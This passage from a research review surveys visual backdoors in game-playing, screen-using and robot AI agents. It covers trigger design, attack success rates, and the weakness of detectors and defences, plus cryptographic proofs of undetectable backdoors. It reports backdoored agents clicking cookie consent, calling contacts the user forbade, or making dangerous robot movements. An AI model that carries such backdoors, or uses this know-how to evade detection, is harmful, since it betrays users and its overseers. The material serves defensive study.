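Counting alarms over a long period would not help much. If one episode in 10,000 is triggered, the overall alarm rate rises only from 3 percent to 3.009 percent. Even a defender who knew the normal rate exactly would need about 15 million episodes to distinguish this increase from chance.

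PolicyGuard judges individual steps, so its false alarms add up faster. For an agent that acts 15 times a second, a false-alarm rate of 10 percent means 5,400 false alarms an hour. Requiring four flagged steps in a row would reduce this to about five an hour if errors at different steps were independent. Under the same assumption, a detection rate of 80 percent per triggered step would fall to about 40 percent for four in a row. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors probably cluster, which would raise the number of false alarms above five an hour.

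Whether a defender can tolerate so many false alarms depends on how disruptive each one is. Switching a game to a backup policy disrupts little. For a car, Vyas and colleagues suggest that the system could hand control to a human after an alarm. If each trip were one episode, the driver would have to take over on about one trip in 33, with about 300 unnecessary takeovers for every trip with a real trigger.

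## Do the findings hold for agents built on vision-language models?

The findings partly hold. Researchers have planted visual backdoors in agents built on vision-language models, with success rates almost as high as in Atari games. But most of the triggers are visible patches or ordinary objects, and little evidence supports the claims that the others are invisible. The main studies also tested few of the detectors developed for smaller networks.

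### Agents that click and robots that move

One kind of agent operates a computer or phone through its screen. *A Survey on the Safety and Security Threats of Computer-Using Agents* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system based on a large language model that uses graphical interfaces as people do. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction, such as to order a product, and responds by clicking, typing or scrolling. Some agents use a single model. Others use one model to plan the next step in words ("click the search button") and a second to locate the button on the screen, a task called visual grounding.

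The other kind controls a robot. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and produces the robot's movements. OpenVLA produces them one token at a time, as a language model produces text. π0 uses flow matching, which turns random numbers step by step into a short, smooth stretch of movement. In simulated homes, a vision-language model may instead choose from ready-made actions, such as picking up a knife.

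Atari agents and agents built on vision-language models both depend on an image encoder, which turns pixels into features. An Atari policy learns what to ignore by playing one game, but the developer of a larger agent usually starts with an encoder that somebody else trained on a huge collection of pictures. Many of these encoders are vision transformers, whose first layer may have a large null space. The agent inherits whatever the encoder ignores, along with any backdoor that somebody planted in it.

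The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on a fairly small set of examples of the agent's task. Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they do little to remove the model's response to it, and an inherited backdoor may survive. An attacker can also add tampered examples to the fine-tuning data, where a few make up a larger share than they would in a big dataset.

The images are also much larger. A phone screenshot of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels contains 7.8 million numbers, about 275 times as many as a Breakout observation. The covariance matrix for Bharti and colleagues' projection would have about 60 trillion entries. Models often shrink large images before processing them, which reduces the computation but also changes the trigger.

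These agents can also read text in the picture. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) exploits this by covering a phone screen with written instructions so faint that people miss them, but an agent with no backdoor still reads them. In one example the text is 3 percent opaque, which for black text on a white page would darken the pixels by about 8 levels out of 255. The paper calls text in this range "strictly invisible", which is doubtful for large letters on a plain background, where people can see very small differences in brightness.

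### Noise patches and overlays on screens

In *VisualTrap*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the visual grounding of the 2- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model. The trigger was a small patch of random noise. The backdoored model chose the patch as the place to click, wherever it was and whatever the instruction. In one example, an agent that was supposed to search for a laptop on eBay and ignore the cookie notice clicked "Accept All" because the patch was on that button. Chen and colleagues' survey lists backdoors as a threat to an agent's reasoning and actions, but this attack suggests that it should list them as a threat to perception too.

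The table shows how often each model chose the patch. Untampered models sometimes did so by chance.

| Test | Untampered models | Backdoored, 2 billion | Backdoored, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding items on a screen | 2.0–3.3% | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Phone tasks, after clean fine-tuning | 0–3.1% | 72.5–75.0% | 86.0–91.4% |
| Web tasks, after clean fine-tuning | 4.3–6.1% | 90.9–94.0% | 97.0–98.4% |
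| Web tasks, with GPT-4o as planner | 6.5–8.5% | 82.2% | 87.5% |
| Desktop tasks, with GPT-4o as planner | 5.3–5.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% |

The backdoor therefore survived the developer's own training on clean data. It was much weaker on desktop screens, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the screens' higher resolution.

When the backdoor was in the vision part of the model, making the noise fainter had little effect on the success rate. This fits the argument that training can make a network respond strongly to a faint trigger. However, the trigger was a compact patch, and Ye and colleagues did not choose its pattern for low sensitivity. They call their faintest triggers "invisible to the human eye", but the main text reports no viewer test to support this.

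It is also debatable who could put such a patch on a screen. *AgentRAE* (2026) argues that attackers can't insert pixels into a phone's screenshots because the operating system produces the screenshots. Its attack uses notifications as triggers instead. But a screenshot includes the pictures that apps and websites display, and Ye and colleagues point out that a product photo, profile picture or video thumbnail could carry the trigger.

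*Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested three phone agents with six Android apps, including WhatsApp and Google Maps. Its attack, VIBMA, hides faint changes in the training screenshots and leaves all the text unchanged. The trigger that later activates the backdoor is easier to see. It is a fixed patch, a small moving ball or a semi-transparent picture over the screen.

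On one of the agents, LLaVA-Mobile, the average success rate was 91 percent for the patch, 86 percent for the ball and 87.5 percent for the overlay. In another test, the agent phoned a contact in 80 to 88 percent of the triggered cases, even though the user had asked it not to call anyone.

The attack worked less well, succeeding 72 to 83 percent of the time, when the user only asked what was on the screen and the right response was to do nothing. Without a trigger, these backdoored agents behaved correctly on only 69 to 87 percent of inputs, compared with 93 to 98 percent for clean agents, so an owner would probably notice the worst of them.

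Wang and colleagues describe the triggers as visually subtle and support this with similarity scores. The moving ball, for example, had a PSNR of 29.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.98. But the small bright square in the earlier comparison of similarity measures was easy to see, and it had the same SSIM and a higher PSNR.

### Ordinary objects as triggers

A trigger can be easy to see if nobody finds it suspicious. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) used a kitchen knife and a vase as triggers for household agents in two simulators. In one simulator, an agent told to clean a room would see the knife, pick it up and put it on the sofa. In the other, the agent would pick up the vase and drop it on the floor. The successful attacks took nine steps on average.

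With Qwen2-VL, the attack succeeded in 78 percent of scenes with the knife and 59 percent of those with the vase. With InternVL3, another open model, the rates were 74 and 81 percent. With GPT-4o, they were only 32 and 56 percent, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support the part of the training that teaches a model to distinguish scenes with and without the trigger. The two open models completed the attacker's single task far more often than their normal tasks, of which they completed only 18 to 34 percent.

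Zhan and colleagues judge stealth by how often the backdoor activates without its trigger. After the full training, it did not activate in either open model in any of the trigger-free test scenes. But those scenes contained no knives, which are common in real kitchens. If an agent carried every knife to the sofa, people would soon notice. A practical trigger object therefore has to be ordinary enough to attract no attention but rare enough not to turn up by accident.

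*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used less conspicuous cues against π0, such as an upside-down cup or a potted plant in the background. The attacks were tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. An attack counted as successful if the robot failed its task with the trigger present. This happened 58 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the tasks and the trigger. The same models failed 1 to 21 percent of tasks without a trigger, so some of the counted successes may have been ordinary failures.

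An older attack, BadVLA, succeeded only 11 to 15 percent of the time with the same triggers on two of the four groups of tasks. BadVLA tries to make the encoder's features differ between clean and triggered images. An and colleagues suggest that this conflicts with the encoder's original training, which led it to produce similar features for an upright cup and an inverted one. If they are right, the encoder's low sensitivity hindered the attack. *FlowHijack* avoids the problem by changing how the model generates movements.

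The backdoor was also quite specific, with a high success rate when the cup was upside down but only about 10 percent when it was upright or on its side. Like the missing brick in Breakout, an upside-down cup consists of familiar parts in an unusual arrangement, so projection might not remove the trigger.

An and colleagues argue that people would be very unlikely to notice such triggers, but their main text doesn't describe a test with human viewers. They also consider whether the robot's movements look normal. They trained the model to keep the harmful movements at about the usual speed, and they show a two-dimensional plot in which the features of normal and harmful movements overlap. A detector might still tell the two apart, because the plot leaves out most of the information in those features.

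### What cameras and compression do to faint patterns

Unlike an attacker who edits a digital image and controls every pixel, one who leaves an object in a room can't control the lighting, the camera's angle and noise, or what the software does to the image afterwards.

Resizing alone can erase a fine pattern. Suppose software halves an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels. Every block of the faint checkerboard described earlier contains two lighter and two darker pixels, so it averages to the original grey. The broad stripes, which people can see easily, remain unchanged.

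JPEG compression has a similar effect. It represents each block of eight by eight pixels as a sum of striped patterns and rounds the strength of each one. The rounding is usually coarsest for fine stripes, so compression tends to destroy patterns that are too fine for people to notice. With the standard rounding table at a quality of 50 out of 100, it would completely remove the checkerboard from a plain grey image.

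Larger and more visible triggers are less affected by image processing. The success rate of VIBMA's moving ball fell from 87 percent to 83 percent with JPEG compression, 82 percent with resizing, and 73 percent with cropping, which can cut off part of the ball. Ye and colleagues' noise patch kept working on images between half and twice the original size, but larger changes in size reduced its success.

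The clearest measurements on a real robot come from *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, which tested printed floor patches on the TurtleBot3. The robot used a small convolutional network, not a vision-language model. Its software shrank camera images from 640 by 480 pixels to 84 by 84, so each pixel the policy received covered about 44 camera pixels.

| Attack on the TurtleBot3 | Success rate |
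|---|---|
| Varied printable patches | 83.5% |
| The same attack, without training for camera variation | 56.7% |
| The same attack, with one fixed patch | 43.4% |
| BadRL | 57.0% |
| TrojDRL | 34.5% |
| SleeperNets | 21.3% |

TrojDRL had produced the attacker's chosen action 99 to 100 percent of the time in Atari games. The camera is only part of the reason for the fall to 34.5 percent, because the robot also used a laser distance sensor that the attacker could not influence. But leaving out the training for changes in size, brightness and partial cover lowered the best attack's success rate by 27 percentage points, even though its patches were plainly visible. The drop would probably be larger for a faint pattern.

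Objects tolerate more variation than faint patterns. The upside-down cup in An and colleagues' study worked at least 95 percent of the time at half, normal and double size, and in three different positions. When they shrank it to a hundredth of its normal size, the rate fell to 21 percent. Zhan and colleagues' knife activated the backdoor 92 percent of the time in places where it had never appeared in training, such as bathrooms and gardens. These tests took place in simulators, where lighting and cameras are more predictable than in a real room. None of these studies compared an object with a faint pattern on the same robot, so it is an inference, though a fairly safe one, that objects tolerate more variation.

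### How faint is "imperceptible"?

Researchers use "imperceptible" for very different changes. Wang and colleagues apply it to their altered training screenshots and also write of "imperceptible visual triggers", even though their triggers are patches, balls and overlays.

In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, a study of robots, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) go further and call a pattern imperceptible even though it changes pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255, about an eighth of the full range. Their triggered images had an average PSNR of 19.9 dB and an SSIM of 0.46. This PSNR corresponds to an average squared pixel change about 42 times that of the faint checkerboard. They later describe the same trigger as "visible but bounded" and say they chose its strength with automated detectors in mind, not human viewers.

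### Defences tested on these agents

Further training on clean examples helps in some cases. When Ye and colleagues planted the backdoor only in the language part of the model, this training cut the attack's success rate from 80 to 40 percent. When the backdoor was in the vision part, it made little difference, even with half as much clean data as in the original training. For *FlowHijack*, 10,000 steps of clean training reduced the attack's success rate from 100 to 68 percent on one group of tasks and from 73 to 56 percent on another.

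An and colleagues also tested a filter that rejects any robot movement ending too far from the task's target. At its strictest setting, 10 centimetres, the filter cut the success rate of an attack that forces the robot into a fixed pose from 100 to 18 percent. An attack that makes the robot narrowly miss its target still succeeded 82 percent of the time. The filter also needs the correct end point for each movement. A simulator can supply this, but a real robot would have to estimate it from the same camera images.

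In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results with Bera, a method that repairs the image before the robot acts on it. A vision transformer represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers, called a visual token, and assigns attention weights that determine how much each token influences the others. Li and colleagues found that in backdoored models, the attention in the deeper layers shifts from the object the robot should handle to the trigger.

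Bera measures how far each token is from the average of tokens from successful clean runs, relative to the normal variation along each direction. It selects the unusual tokens that also attract strong attention in the deeper layers. It then blanks out the corresponding parts of the image, and a separately trained decoder fills them in from their surroundings. Bera doesn't change the robot's own model, but the defender needs access to the model's tokens and attention weights.

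Bharti and colleagues' projection lacks this comparison with normal variation. Bera makes it on internal features, though, not on pixels.

Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA and DexGraspVLA, another robot model, on four real-world tasks, such as grasping a can and shaking hands. The trigger was a checkerboard image that covered a tenth of the camera's view and made the robot perform a dangerous movement, such as hitting a table. They compared Bera with five older defences. UNICORN and BTI-DBF(P) try to reconstruct the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. ZIP blurs the image and regenerates the detail, while SampDetox adds noise and removes it again. DeDe blanks out random parts of the image and rebuilds them.

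The first two columns of figures average both models and all four tasks, 240 trials in total. The last column covers DexGraspVLA only.

| Defence | Task success without trigger | Attack success rate | Task success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 93.3% | not given |
| UNICORN | 74.6% | 71.3% | 8.3% |
| SampDetox | 73.8% | 71.3% | 12.5% |
| ZIP | 66.3% | 63.3% | 15.8% |
| BTI-DBF(P) | 77.1% | 57.5% | 18.3% |
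| DeDe | 78.8% | 44.2% | 34.2% |
| Bera | 82.9% | 6.7% | 74.2% |

Across the eight combinations of model and task, Bera reduced the attack success rate from 90–97 percent to 3–13 percent. Each combination had only 30 trials, so a rate of 3 percent means one successful attack. Even when Bera prevented the dangerous movement, the robot sometimes failed the user's task. The figures for DexGraspVLA imply that this happened in about one in six triggered trials.

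All the triggers in these tests were visible. Besides the checkerboard, Li and colleagues tried a circular block and a red bottle cap. The bottle cap was the hardest to remove, which they attribute to how well it fits the scene. A faint pattern over the whole image would pose a different problem for Bera, because it might not make any single token stand out. If it made them all stand out, Bera would have no clean surroundings from which to rebuild the image.

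### Detectors from smaller networks

Trigger reconstruction was properly tested on robots in the comparison, and it did poorly. Screen agents add a further difficulty because a model with Ye and colleagues' backdoor clicks wherever the patch is. Neural Cleanse would therefore have no fixed output to find, as with one of the Atari agents.

The main experiments on VisualTrap, VIBMA, BEAT, FlowHijack and Bera did not include projection onto the safe subspace, frequency-spectrum detectors, activation clustering or channel pruning. They also left out the detectors built for game-playing agents (Vyas and colleagues' activation ranges, BehaviorGuard, PolicyGuard, BIRD and SHINE). Ye and colleagues suggest looking for unusual frequencies in screenshots and for clicks in unexpected places, but tested neither idea.

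Some of these methods would need substantial changes. BIRD relies on a network that predicts reward, which a model trained only on example actions doesn't have. BehaviorGuard works with a short list of actions, whereas a click can land on any of 2.6 million pixels on the phone screen described above. PolicyGuard might be easier to adapt, since it needs only observations and actions, but Guo and Huang used 20,000 clean episodes of each game. Li and colleagues' entire collection has only 1,600 demonstrations from four robots, and more than half of them include a trigger.

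## Could a backdoor be hidden from every practical detector?

In theory it could, at least in some simple networks. Cryptographers have proved that no fast test can find certain backdoors, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. The proofs do not cover the deep networks that image-based agents use, and they are about detecting a backdoor in the model rather than detecting its trigger.

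### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) define undetectability with a guessing test. A tester receives a model that is equally likely to come from an honest training program or a backdooring one, and has to guess which. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester does noticeably better than a coin toss, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Every efficient detector, including those not yet invented, would then have an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5.

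Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the tester's access. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and look at the answers, while a white-box tester can also read the weights. A backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access may be obvious to a tester who can read the weights.

### What the proofs cover

The black-box result applies to any classifier. It relies on digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model changes its answer only when the input contains a valid signature. To find even one such input, a tester would have to forge a signature. Reading the weights doesn't make forgery easier, so a trigger search like Neural Cleanse would fail too. The weights might still reveal that the model checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this.

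The white-box results cover networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and never trained. The attacker trains the network as instructed, on the data the customer specified, and tampers only with the random numbers. Even a tester who has all the weights and the training data can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one.

| Network | Tester's access | Assumption |
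|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| One hidden layer, cosine units | Weights and training data | Certain problems about grids of points, called lattices, are hard |
| One hidden layer, ReLU units | Weights and training data | Finding a planted clique is hard |

Nobody has proved these assumptions, but the lattice problems also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A fast detector for the cosine networks would therefore be a breakthrough in code-breaking. A customer could block the white-box attacks by providing the random numbers, but this helps little if the supplier also designs the training.

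### Why one planted direction is hard to find

In the ReLU network, the weights of each hidden unit form a vector. Without a backdoor, these vectors vary equally in all directions. The backdoor makes them vary slightly more along one secret direction, and shifting an input along that direction triggers it.

Suppose there are 10,000 units with 10,000 weights each. The variance is 1 in every direction except the secret one, where it is 1.7, and the secret direction involves only 100 of the 10,000 inputs. Someone who knows the direction can measure the variance along it with a typical chance error of only about 0.014, so the excess of 0.7 is easy to detect.

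Someone who doesn't know the direction could calculate where the vectors vary most, as Bharti and colleagues do with images. But with as many vectors as dimensions, chance alone produces directions with an apparent variance of almost 4, so the planted direction doesn't stand out. Checking one input at a time also fails, because each of the 100 inputs receives only a hundredth of the extra variance, or 0.007, which is half the typical chance error. Checking every set of 100 inputs could work in principle, but there are about 10²⁴² sets.

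A shortcut might exist, but finding one would also solve the planted clique problem. That problem is to find a hidden subgroup of people who all know each other, within a large group where every other pair is equally likely to be acquainted or not. Nobody knows a fast way to do this when the subgroup is much smaller than the square root of the whole group's size.

If the secret direction involved only ten inputs, though, the variance of each would rise by 0.07, about five times the chance error, and a simple check could find those inputs.

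### A planted direction in modern networks

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. A trained classifier's latent space, the space of its internal features, already has directions that separate one class from another, such as ships from trucks. The backdoor strengthens one of these directions, so a tester would have to work out whether that direction was planted or learned.

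Eggen and colleagues conjecture that no practical test can detect such a backdoor, but they don't prove it. A proof would probably require a mathematical description of honestly trained weights, which nobody has. The backdoor's secret is also less well hidden than in the original theory, because a tester can estimate a direction that separates two classes. The conjecture applies only when the defender has no clean models for comparison.

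Another 2026 paper, *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* by Choudhary and colleagues, gives a proof of undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues point out that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model whose weights have added random noise, not with the original model.

Eggen and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network, image collection and intended error. The table shows how often the trigger caused the intended error in five of them. Pruning removes weights, and clipping limits their size.

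| Network and intended error | Clean network | Backdoored network | After pruning | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil as eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% |
| ResNet-18, ship as truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes as debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% |
| Vision transformer, lymphocyte as monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% |
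| Vision transformer, car as truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, and no defence completely removed a backdoor while leaving the model usable. This is evidence that the backdoors resist a handful of methods, but it doesn't show that they would resist every efficient test. Accuracy on clean images also fell by up to 9 percentage points in ResNet-18, which a careful customer might notice.

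In nine of the 16 tests, the trigger fooled the clean network more than half the time, so it clearly failed Kiourti and colleagues' requirement that a trigger not affect a normal model. Much of the attack's success in those tests came from the trigger acting as an ordinary adversarial example, which the backdoor made more reliable.

### Hidden in the weights, visible in the image

A backdoor can be hard to find in the weights even if its trigger is easy to see. In the ReLU proof, the trigger's length must exceed the length of the image vector divided by the extra variance. With the example's extra variance of 0.7, the trigger would be at least 1.4 times as long as the image vector. Spreading it evenly over 100 of 10,000 pixels would change each of those pixels by about 14 times the typical pixel value, which would probably appear as conspicuous specks. A backdoor with less extra variance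 would be harder to find in the weights but would require a larger trigger.

Eggen and colleagues' trigger is a smooth pattern that can extend across the image. They estimate its visibility by comparing the features that another network computes for clean and triggered images, rather than by testing it on people. In one experiment, stronger penalties on the pattern's size reduced the attack success rate from 100 to 35 percent. They state that any undetectability applies to the change in the weights, not to the trigger.

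A defender may therefore still catch the trigger when someone uses it. In the cosine and ReLU networks, the same pattern works on every input, so one clean image and its triggered copy would reveal it. The proofs also don't rule out detectors such as BehaviorGuard, which look for the trigger's effect on an agent's actions.

### When defence is possible in principle

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a defender who has both the model and a suspicious input. In their game, the attacker chooses an honest function, and the trigger input is drawn at random. The attacker must then change the function's output on the trigger, while changing it on at most a small share ε of all inputs. The trigger must be random because otherwise the defender might have no way to tell which function was the original.

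With unlimited computing time, the defender can use the model to label many small random samples, learn a new function from each, and take a vote among these functions on the suspicious input. Small samples rarely contain an altered answer, so the vote usually gives the unaltered one. If the vote differs from the model's answer, the defender rejects the input.

This works if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions of a given type can assign every possible combination of labels. The proof implies an error rate of at most about 15*d*ε. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, this bound is 1.5 percent. If *d* is 10 million, which is more realistic for a deep network, the same bound would require a backdoor that affects only one input in 10 billion.

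A defender with limited time can still succeed if a fast algorithm can learn the type of function being defended from examples. But Christiano and colleagues also prove that no fast defence works for all reasonably small logic circuits, assuming attackers can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything useful from its code. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so under the same assumption no fast defence works for every network.

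This doesn't mean ordinary training produces such networks. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned training data can't make the trigger rule cryptographically hard to recover. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training.

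Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models recognised it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 positions, both stayed near 50 percent, so both the attack and the detection failed.

But the defender needs examples with and without the trigger, which may be very hard to get. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, as in the backdoors described above.

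### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. It compares this to washing hands without checking for germs first.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts correctly on most inputs, but an attacker may have corrupted its answer to 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks the program for 20 + 17 and 30 − 17, then for the sum of the results, 37 + 13. The attacker can't predict these questions, so the answers are probably right. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

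The same principle works for some machine-learning models. If the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, the defender can query the model at random points on a line through the suspicious input and extrapolate. This works wherever the trigger lies, unlike projection onto the safe subspace. But the basic method can multiply the model's usual error by 20 times the number of input values, or about 560,000 for a Breakout observation. *Oblivious Defense* also covers polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs, but a good Breakout policy is unlikely to come close to any of these types of function.

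A simpler option is to run the model on several copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and average its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) prove that this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the model less accurate. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, though people may be more likely to see it.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

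Removing a known trigger may leave the backdoor in place. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger shifts a classifier's internal features. They then searched for "alternative triggers", which are other image changes that produce a similar shift and the same wrong label.

Two repair methods, BAN and NAD, retrain a suspect model to weaken its backdoor. On CIFAR-10, BAN reduced the original triggers' success rates to 8 to 21 percent, but alternative triggers still worked 74 to 87 percent of the time. After NAD, the original triggers succeeded 7 to 10 percent of the time and the alternatives 63 to 85 percent.

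Some of the alternative triggers may be ordinary adversarial examples. The search for them could change each pixel by up to 32 levels out of 255. Within the same limit, a standard adversarial attack that ignored the backdoor's feature direction made the network predict the attacker's label on 94 to 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images before any repair. The search favours the backdoor's direction, but producing the attacker's label doesn't prove that a trigger works through the backdoor. Running the same search on a network that never had a backdoor would help separate the two explanations.

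If Abad and colleagues are right, a backdoor is easier to detect, because a defender needs to find only one of the many patterns that activate it. It is also harder to remove, because teaching the model to ignore that pattern may leave the others working. When they retrained CIFAR-10 models to ignore alternative triggers, those same triggers still succeeded more than 95 percent of the time for three of the four attacks.

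The same problem could affect BIRD and SHINE, which retrain an agent to ignore a reconstructed trigger. The retrained agent could score well in the game with the original trigger on screen even if other triggers still work. However, Abad and colleagues used the model's weights to compute a separate pattern for each image, so an attacker using their method would need live access to the agent's input, as with BadRL.
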